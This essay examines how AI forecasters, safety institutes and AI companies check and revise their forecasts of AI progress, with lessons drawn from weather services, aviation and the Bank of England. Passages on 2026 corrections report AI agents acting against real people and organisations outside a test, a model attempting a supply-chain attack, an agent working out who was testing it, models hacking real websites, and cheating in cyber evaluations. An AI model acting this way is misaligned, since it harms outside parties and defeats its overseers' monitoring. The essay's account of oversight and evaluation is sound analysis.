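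Nobody can yet say whether these revisions were too small. AI could master every benchmark and still spread slowly through the economy, so a year of fast benchmark progress need not change a forecast for 2040 very much. The direction of future revisions will be a better test. Forecasters who use their evidence properly should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because they would already have made the change. Six upward revisions in a row would therefore be evidence of bias, though a single one is not. It is also unclear how many panellists had read the institute's report or looked at their own scores, so we cannot conclude from the panel that forecasters ignored a correction they had been given.

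Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, did examine his own misses. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but the best score passed that level within months. His forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro was also much too low. He puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, higher than the institute's figure, though the set of problems changes over time. Three other forecasts fell within his stated ranges or seemed likely to. One was a METR time horizon of about six hours at the end of 2026, nearly double the panel's median.

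Todd identified two mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, much as the OBR did with its halfway rule. He also thought of benchmark scores in points instead of proportions. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can do well sooner than one would expect. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. He is judging himself on a handful of questions, some still open, but he did at least name errors he could avoid next time.

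Neither correction would have been enough to forecast AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having a new insight, and he could not have worked out its size from trends in benchmark scores.

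### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts have been too high. AI Digest's participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public sooner. The participants also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, although they had good reasons to expect a high score, including companies' efforts to improve on that benchmark. Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for the miss and thought it might be due to chance.

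Errors had differed by subject in a similar way in an earlier AI forecasting tournament, held with cash prizes on the public site Metaculus. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasts of 2025 revenue, by contrast, were too low, so the direction of error can change even for the same broad kind of question.

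Some survey forecasts have shown no clear error in either direction. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged them, taken together, "just right". Faster progress since then may have made some of those answers look worse.

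The leaders of AI companies have often named dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal, had come true on time. Three of the four misses were forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth was a much older prediction by the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

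A tally like this counts a forecast that comes true a month late the same as one that is wrong by decades. It also covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Todd instead measured the delay and thought company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18. If he is right, a reader who allowed for the delay would have done better with the leaders' forecasts than with the superforecasters', even though the leaders had money and reputations at stake.

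Such delays used to be much longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 their colleague Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many more, but it collects failures, so it cannot show how often early researchers were right. These cases show that a field can be too optimistic for decades and then too pessimistic, so someone who learned only from the pioneers' mistakes would have been badly prepared for the 2020s.

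### Revising too far

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has revised its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what happened in 2025. Progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By the time of the comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate coding in 2029, and Eli Lifland expected this in the early 2030s.

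They then revised their dates earlier. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Three forecasting methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, and it reported feeling somewhat more confident.

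Less than three months later the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Everyone in the group now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

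Within days of a surprising result, the group published the odds its model had given and began looking for faults in the model. This was much faster than the panel's revisions, and faster still than the OBR's. The new forecast may still be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether the new date was right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists revisions made at the same time by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and many sceptics. Since METR's report prompted much of this rethinking, the revisions should not count as independent evidence.

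Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely confirmed METR's findings, came to think that people had gone too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, and that this explains much of the acceleration. He also distrusts the company's informal polls, in which staff reported working up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. A survey at OpenAI implied a gain of only about 1.3 times, but staff were comparing the latest models with GPT-5.2, so the figure leaves out any gain GPT-5.2 had already brought.

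Tadepalli also calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters react strongly to signs of fast progress and weakly to signs of slow progress, their predicted dates will become too early even when the evidence is balanced. For example, if someone moves a forecast two years earlier after each fast surprise and six months later after each slow one, five of each will make the forecast seven and a half years earlier. Slow surprises do occur. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, such as AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by then, but that this progress had not happened.

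A correction based on a few large misses could do similar harm. Suppose AI Digest's participants had multiplied the odds in all their forecasts by the factor that would have made their Cybench forecast correct. They would have predicted 65% on FrontierMath, where the outcome was 40.7%, and 95% on SWE-bench Verified, where their forecast was already too high. A correction based on the average error across the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have been much smaller, and would have reduced their typical miss only from 10.1 points to 9.0. Even that gain overstates how well the method works, because the correction is tested on the same four results used to calculate it.

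## How AI safety institutes and AI companies handle their own forecasts

AI risk bodies publish few dated forecasts that a later reader could score. Their reports mostly contain test results, trend lines and ratings such as "low risk". Independent forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, by contrast, can publish a date, get it wrong and publish a new one three months later. Staff at AI risk bodies may well keep and score forecasts in private, since much of their work is secret, but the published reports can't show whether they do.

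### Trends without dates

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) in 2023 so that the country would not be "caught off guard" by AI progress, according to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. That aim requires some expectation about the future, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, warns that it "should not be read as a forecast". The report summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. In early 2023 the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they could complete tasks that take an expert over an hour, and AISI estimated that the length of task they could complete was doubling at least every eight months.

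A reader can easily turn the trend into a forecast. If models could manage one-hour tasks in mid-2025 and the length doubled every eight months, they would manage tasks of about 2.8 hours a year later. If the length instead doubled every four months, they would manage eight-hour tasks, almost three times the reader's forecast. AISI would have made no error, because it never said that the trend would continue and it described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. This caution is honest, but it leaves AISI without a forecast of its own to compare with the result.

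AISI has nevertheless publicly compared newer results with its earlier trends. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was now doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. Within half a year, then, AISI had found that anyone relying on its earlier trend would have underestimated AI, as most independent forecasters had.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from changes in the tests. In mid-2026 AISI also reported that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks under the old limit and two-hour tasks under a higher one, and its successor completes four-hour tasks under the higher limit. Comparing the successor's result with the old model's original one-hour result shows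 two doublings, but one of them came from raising the limit. Testers have to rerun the old model under the new conditions to measure the improvement between models. Cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber evaluations, can also inflate scores if testers miss it.

The institute has also collected other people's predictions. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI to interview AI researchers who disagreed about how soon AI would automate their work. The same year it coordinated the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which set out findings and areas of disagreement. Surveys of disagreement are useful to ministers but hard to score as forecasts, because some expert will be right whatever happens. AISI's joint work with the American centre has dealt mainly with the present. In July 2026, for example, the two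 bodies reported that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### Anthropic's forecasting clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a rule that relied on forecasting. The policy is a voluntary framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. Because testing happens at intervals, a model might become dangerous between two rounds. The first version therefore called for tests to leave a buffer for a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. To set such a buffer, testers have to predict what a bigger model will be able to do.

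After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortcomings. Three were procedural, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. The fourth was that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, because existing techniques could not give confident predictions. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". If that is a serious possibility, Anthropic's 2024 argument for accepting rough predictions is much weaker.

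In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with a weaker requirement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff who carried out a comprehensive assessment to "make informal forecasts" of how far test results would improve before the next assessment, which was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would try to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgements about risk.

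This arrangement was unusually good for learning because the forecasts were short, concerned tests that staff were going to repeat anyway, and could be checked within months. If staff expected a model to score 40% on a test in the next round and it scored 55%, the signed error would be +15 points. Five tests run twice a year would give staff ten such errors annually, although errors from the same round would be correlated. The clause did not specify how staff should record the forecasts or who should score them, and Anthropic may have recorded and scored them without announcing it.

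Anthropic removed the clause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not require anyone to estimate when a model will reach a danger threshold. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months that includes plans for monitoring and reducing risks. Each report must also review changes to safeguards, missed safety goals and decisions to use new models inside the company since the previous report. Anthropic must discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable given what it has since learned. This comes close to scoring a forecast, but a decision can look reasonable afterwards because the people who made it were lucky.

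In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that the report's section on misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) covered only existing models. He wanted Anthropic to say how it expected the risk to change and whether its preparations were on schedule, though he conceded that the report was already 186 pages long.

Other companies' early frameworks also relied on prediction. OpenAI said in its 2023 Preparedness Framework that it would forecast how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, called for early-warning tests with a safety buffer, which raises the same difficulty Anthropic ran into.

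### A threshold that depends on a forecast

One of Anthropic's current thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, cannot be applied without a forecast. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. That rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Staff therefore have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution, as well as how fast it will be in the future.

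"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate gives 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Small errors in the estimated rate therefore produce large errors in the estimated gain. METR's range for Anthropic's recent pace is 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which in this example would mean a gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold in a year.

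With so much uncertainty, careful assessors can easily disagree about whether models have crossed the early-warning threshold, as METR and Anthropic did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

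Under the older policy, Version 2.2, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Version 3.4 considers the automation threshold met if Anthropic determines that its conditions hold. Doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold would have carried more weight under the old rule, but the two versions define the threshold differently, so METR's finding does not establish what the old rule would have required.

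Anthropic also changed the wording of the threshold in April and July 2026. The July version, which took effect a week before the date the August report covers, clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, if other sources of progress weakened enough to halve the rate and AI doubled it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue instead of accelerating. That is sensible as long as the other sources stay weak, but if they recover, the acceleration their decline had masked will appear quickly.

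Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify or get around a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic's explanation is that further problems came up in discussion and that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Whatever the motive, changing a definition makes earlier predictions harder to score. Someone who predicted in February that no model would cross the threshold by August could be right under one wording and wrong under another. Forecasters had the same problem when OpenAI dropped its persuasion category before their question about it had an answer.

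### What outside reviewers can check

Outside reviewers have changed what Anthropic publishes. In 2025, an internal team and METR each reviewed the company's pilot risk report. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its argument and evidence, and Anthropic said the process led it to revise its threat models substantially.

METR was harsher about the first full report, from February 2026, which argued that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted this conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic then planned changes to the text, and METR published its original review beside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed. A risk team should worry about poor support even for a correct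 conclusion, because the same reasoning may fail next time.

The terms of such reviews affect how informative they are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto right makes published reviews less informative as a group, because readers would never see any that the company blocked. METR got better terms for its November review, including extensive access to private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact.

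Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to get a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that crosses the automation threshold and omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Under the policy, a third party also checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. This check explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so a risk team that consistently underestimated AI could still pass it.

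### Dated goals for safety work

Anthropic publishes dated predictions about its own safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals with target dates, and the company archives old goals with their results. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, 87 days early.

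The entry has a date, a reason, a test of success and an outcome, which is most of what a forecast register needs. It lacks a probability, so the Brier score for a success would be 0.16 if "moderate confidence" means 60% and 0.04 if it means 80%. The people who set the goals also do the work, so they can improve their record by choosing easier goals. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it, and outsiders can use the archive to check.

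A register like this measures how well a company predicts its engineers' work, which is a different skill from predicting danger. The company needs both to have its safeguards ready in time.

### Duties under the new laws

The clearest official request for a forecast is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Anthropic has signed the Code, and its own policy says that it handles regulatory requirements in separate documents, so it may have given regulators the estimates that are missing from its public policy. Regulators could score such estimates if they keep successive versions.

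The Code also expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but does not clarify what this means in practice.

American state laws mainly require AI developers to publish documents and report incidents. Some of these laws built on Anthropic's policy and similar ones at 11 other companies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called a first among the states. These requirements expose failures after they happen, but they will help with forecasting only if the frameworks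 contain forecasts that an auditor can check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Evaluators on site could see an internal forecast before anyone knew the outcome, which would make the forecast much harder to rewrite later.

### What a high estimate costs

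Anthropic's own experts draft its Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the report is adequate. Both work for a company that earns money by selling the models the report covers.

An AI company that finds its model dangerous can face large expenses and delays. Under Version 2.2, a model that crossed certain thresholds needed a higher standard of security, which Anthropic expected to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic might have had to withdraw the model or pause training. Version 3.4 still provides for delays in some circumstances, for example if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A forecaster who wanted to avoid a delay could therefore understate the model's capabilities or overstate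 how close competitors are to matching it.

Some incentives favour high estimates. A company can impress customers and investors by describing its models as powerful, and a government institute can more easily defend its budget if ministers believe the danger is growing. Anthropic has also accepted commercial costs. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that safety and security could keep up with development. A company that cared only about sales would not have done this, although one pause cannot show how its staff normally estimate risk.

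Anthropic's policy lets employees report suspected violations anonymously, and to someone other than the officer responsible for the policy if they prefer. The company also promises not to impose agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These rules protect employees who report a broken commitment, but it is less clear that they would help a forecaster whose estimates are merely higher than their manager would like.

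### Changes of leadership and mandate

These bodies have changed quickly. When AISI's chair joined the government in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, with Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal as research directors and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Irving was chief scientist by October 2024. According to a note on an older AISI post, the institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Adam Beaumont was its director by December 2025. The trends report published ten months after the name change still covered emotional dependence on AI and the use of AI in politics, although the new name suggested a narrower mandate.

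AISI tested models with the US AI Safety Institute in late 2024. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and was AISI's partner under that name by July 2026. At OpenAI, a team studied how to control AI much more capable than people for less than a year before the company disbanded it in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

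These dates do not prove that anyone forgot a lesson. When an institute grows from one researcher to more than 30 in a year, almost nobody there can remember an old forecast, because most of the staff are new rather than because veterans have left. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026, so it has changed faster than staff turn over at many organisations. The company keeps the old versions online with a log of changes, so outsiders can see that the forecasting clause was removed.

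### Corrections made in public

AI risk bodies made at least five corrections in public in 2026. Two changed a published estimate or rating, and the other three changed a procedure or a release plan:

| Body | Date | Correction | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | May | Models had exceeded its earlier cyber trend | An estimate of the pace of progress |
| Anthropic | August | Biological risk had been higher than it said in February | A published risk rating |
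| OpenAI | September to November | Paused its strongest models and added reviews | A procedure |
| AISI | October | Tightened the security of its tests | A procedure |
| Anthropic | November | Paused general release of new advanced models | A release plan |

Anthropic's August correction came closest to scoring an earlier judgement. The company uses automated filters to block help with biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic had not noticed it when it published its first Risk Report in February. In August it revised the report's rating for the worse. Better forecasts of AI progress would not have prevented this error, because the rating depended on the filters running and nobody had checked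 that they were.

The same report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The February rating may still have been right, since Anthropic had more capable models by the time of the later report and was less certain about them. Ratings given in words make this hard to judge. If "low" could mean anything from one chance in 10,000 to one in 100, the true risk could rise a hundredfold without changing the rating.

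AISI changed its security procedures after AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It disclosed the incident, described the changes and the work still to do on 1 October, and three weeks later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. AISI had seen a milder sign of trouble in April, when an agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out some of its research activities, despite initial countermeasures. A stronger response then might not have prevented the later incident, because finding out who runs a test is very different from attacking someone outside it. AISI had not published an estimate of how likely such an escape was, so it had no public forecast to correct.

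Anthropic discovered a similar failure only because OpenAI had disclosed one. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, set out the dates from Anthropic's own account. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

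Figures from Mowshowitz help to explain the delay. In one evaluation, AI models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding one of the three. But the internet connection was open every time, so a single check of the test environment could have revealed it.

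OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause corrected a procedure rather than a stated forecast. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would require one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. It will also prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. These usually rely on assumptions about what a model can do, which could later be scored.

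These corrections show that AI risk bodies can change course within weeks, far faster than the OBR changed its productivity forecast. But a body can respond well to accidents and still have a persistent forecasting bias, because an estimate that runs a little low every six months causes no emergency and is easier to explain away than an escaped model.

### How the bodies defend their record

These bodies can reasonably say they are too young to have a long record of forecasts to score. AISI, for example, is three years old. Their age excuses the lack of a record on predictions about 2035, but not on predictions of the next round of test results. For at least a year, Anthropic's policy called for such short-term forecasts.

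Secrecy is a better reason for publishing little, but it does not prevent organisations from scoring their forecasts internally. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tests so that nobody can misuse them, and a company that announced when its next model would reach a threshold would also reveal its commercial plans. But Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could compare successive reports even if the public cannot.

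Anthropic's main defence of its changing policy is that it has learned. GovAI partly agrees, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company will not follow. Critics reply that people had relied on Anthropic's commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the February rewrite broke promises that had influenced important decisions. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

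Anthropic's changes to its rules since February are mixed, whereas changes made only for convenience should nearly all loosen the rules. The company made the policy stricter by giving its Trust the power to request outside reviews and requiring itself to disclose when it redacts a report. But it also stopped guaranteeing all regular staff access to the unredacted reports, and defined its automation threshold in a way that makes it harder to cross.

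## What would make an AI risk body learn from its errors

Weather services, the aviation industry and the Bank of England have developed ways to learn from failed forecasts or near-accidents. AI risk bodies could copy parts of these methods, although they lack some of the conditions that made the methods work.

### Daily feedback in weather forecasting

In the rain forecasts that Brier checked in 1950, the highest probabilities were much too high. American forecasters later largely corrected this. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

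Weather forecasters got unusually good practice from their job. The National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. "Rain" meant at least 0.01 inches in the official gauge, so forecasters soon learned the answer and had little reason to dispute it. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters at one office in five months. An AI risk body that settled twelve questions a year would need about 64 years to collect as many. The weather service also made scoring routine. By 1967 a regional office had issued a memorandum on using a printout of past results to improve rain probabilities. NOAA, the service's parent agency, has published charts of yearly errors in temperature forecasts going back to 1972.

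Some weather forecasters have shaded their numbers, even though they have less reason to than most forecasters because they don't lose contracts when it rains. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 weather forecasters and found that beliefs about how the public read the forecasts influenced about half of them. Some moved their numbers towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain.

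The forecasters at that one St. Louis office were well calibrated on the chance of rain at a given place, which they forecast daily. But when Winkler and Murphy asked them an unfamiliar question, the chance of rain somewhere in the metropolitan area, their answers were much too low. Modest chances of rain at several places can combine into a large chance of rain in at least one of them. An AI risk team could make the same mistake when it moves from forecasting whether one company's model will do something to forecasting whether any company's model will.

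Frequent feedback also fails to correct forecasts if the forecaster's tools distort them. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that when this American broadcaster gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. They suspected the software that staff used to edit forecasts. When staff changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", the software adjusted the probability to match, and it apparently treated all chances below 30% as much the same. The company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from its website every day for 14 months.

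Government forecasters did better in a later comparison of almost 13 million forecasts. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, measured skill, which is the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the Brier score of someone who always states the average frequency of rain. For the next day in the cooler months, the National Weather Service scored 47% and The Weather Channel 42%. The government forecasts slightly understated the chance of rain, averaging 20.1% while it rained 21.8% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the study counted a blank as 0%, although the service usually left out chances of 10% as well.

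Like weather forecasters, AI risk bodies can get quick feedback, because they test each new model and see the results within weeks. But they have far fewer outcomes to learn from, and they lack a consistent measure like the rain gauge, because models become too capable for a test within a year or two and testers have to replace it. A company's risk team also has much more to gain from slanting a forecast than weather forecasters do.

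### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what happened, and NASA staff remove the names, add the accounts to a public database and alert the industry to urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within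 ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often, because people choose whether to file them. If reports of a fault double, the fault may have become more common, or pilots may have heard about it and started looking for it. Near-miss reports are therefore more useful for choosing what to forecast than for scoring forecasts.

AI companies already have near misses to share. Anthropic found its models' intrusions into real websites only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, a warning that reached Anthropic without any arrangement for sharing it. No organization collects near-miss reports from AI companies as NASA does in aviation. The new state laws require companies to report serious incidents to governments that can fine them, which gives companies little reason to volunteer minor ones. An engineer who sees an agent probing the edge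 of its test environment needs somewhere to report it where neither the employer nor a regulator will use the report against anyone. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because so few companies build the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one was involved.

### What the Bank of England changed

The Bank of England, which sets British interest rates, badly underestimated the inflation of 2021 and 2022. It asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its forecasting. In 2024 he made twelve recommendations, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them in its paper *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication*. One was that staff should highlight significant errors and trace their sources.

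The staff published the results in January 2026 in the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report*, along with the code and data. By then the Bank had improved how its main model treats energy prices and had started to assume that interest rates affect the economy faster. It had also begun to review the economy's capacity more than once a year, and to rely less on a single central forecast and more on scenarios. The next *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) discussed the lessons, so people reading the new forecast could also see the old errors.

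But the Bank still overestimated unemployment on average at every horizon from 2015 to 2025, even though its evaluation office had identified this tendency in 2015. A simple model that extrapolated from past unemployment would have been more accurate up to a year ahead, though repeated extensions of the pandemic job support scheme explain part of the difference. It is too early to tell whether the changes since 2024 will reduce this bias.

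The Bank's wage forecasts show the risk of correcting too confidently for past errors. Between 2015 and 2019, wage growth averaged 0.8 percentage points below the Bank's two-year-ahead forecasts. Between 2022 and 2025, it averaged 3.1 points above them. If the Bank had permanently subtracted 0.8 points from its forecasts, the later error would have been 3.9 points.

Bank staff also separated failed assumptions from failures of the model. In late 2022, inflation was 8.2 percentage points above the August 2021 forecast, which had assumed much lower energy prices. Staff reran that forecast with actual energy prices and found that these explained about four points of the error. They could not explain later errors this way, so they re-examined how the model links wages and prices.

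The Bank could defend its overall record because it had published forecasts every quarter and a separate statistics office supplied the outcomes. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that its inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. A government could order a similar review of an AI institute, but at most AI risk bodies the reviewer would find few published forecasts to check, and the body itself would have run many of the tests used to judge them.

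### A register of short-range questions

An AI risk body could start by keeping a forecast register. A useful entry fixes the wording, the test conditions and the judge before anyone knows the answer, as in this invented example:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | When will a model first complete 20 of our 40 network-attack exercises without human help? |
| Forecast | 12 months, with an 80% chance of between 5 and 29 months |
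| Reason | The best model completes 10 today, twice as many as a year ago |
| Conditions | Current version of the exercises, same computing budget for every model |
| Judge | A named tester outside the forecasting team |
| Decision affected | When to start building a safeguard that takes 12 months |

Even rain forecasts need precise definitions, and AI forecasts leave much more room for confusion. Winkler and Murphy reported that only 40% of weather service forecasters preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred to define it as the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

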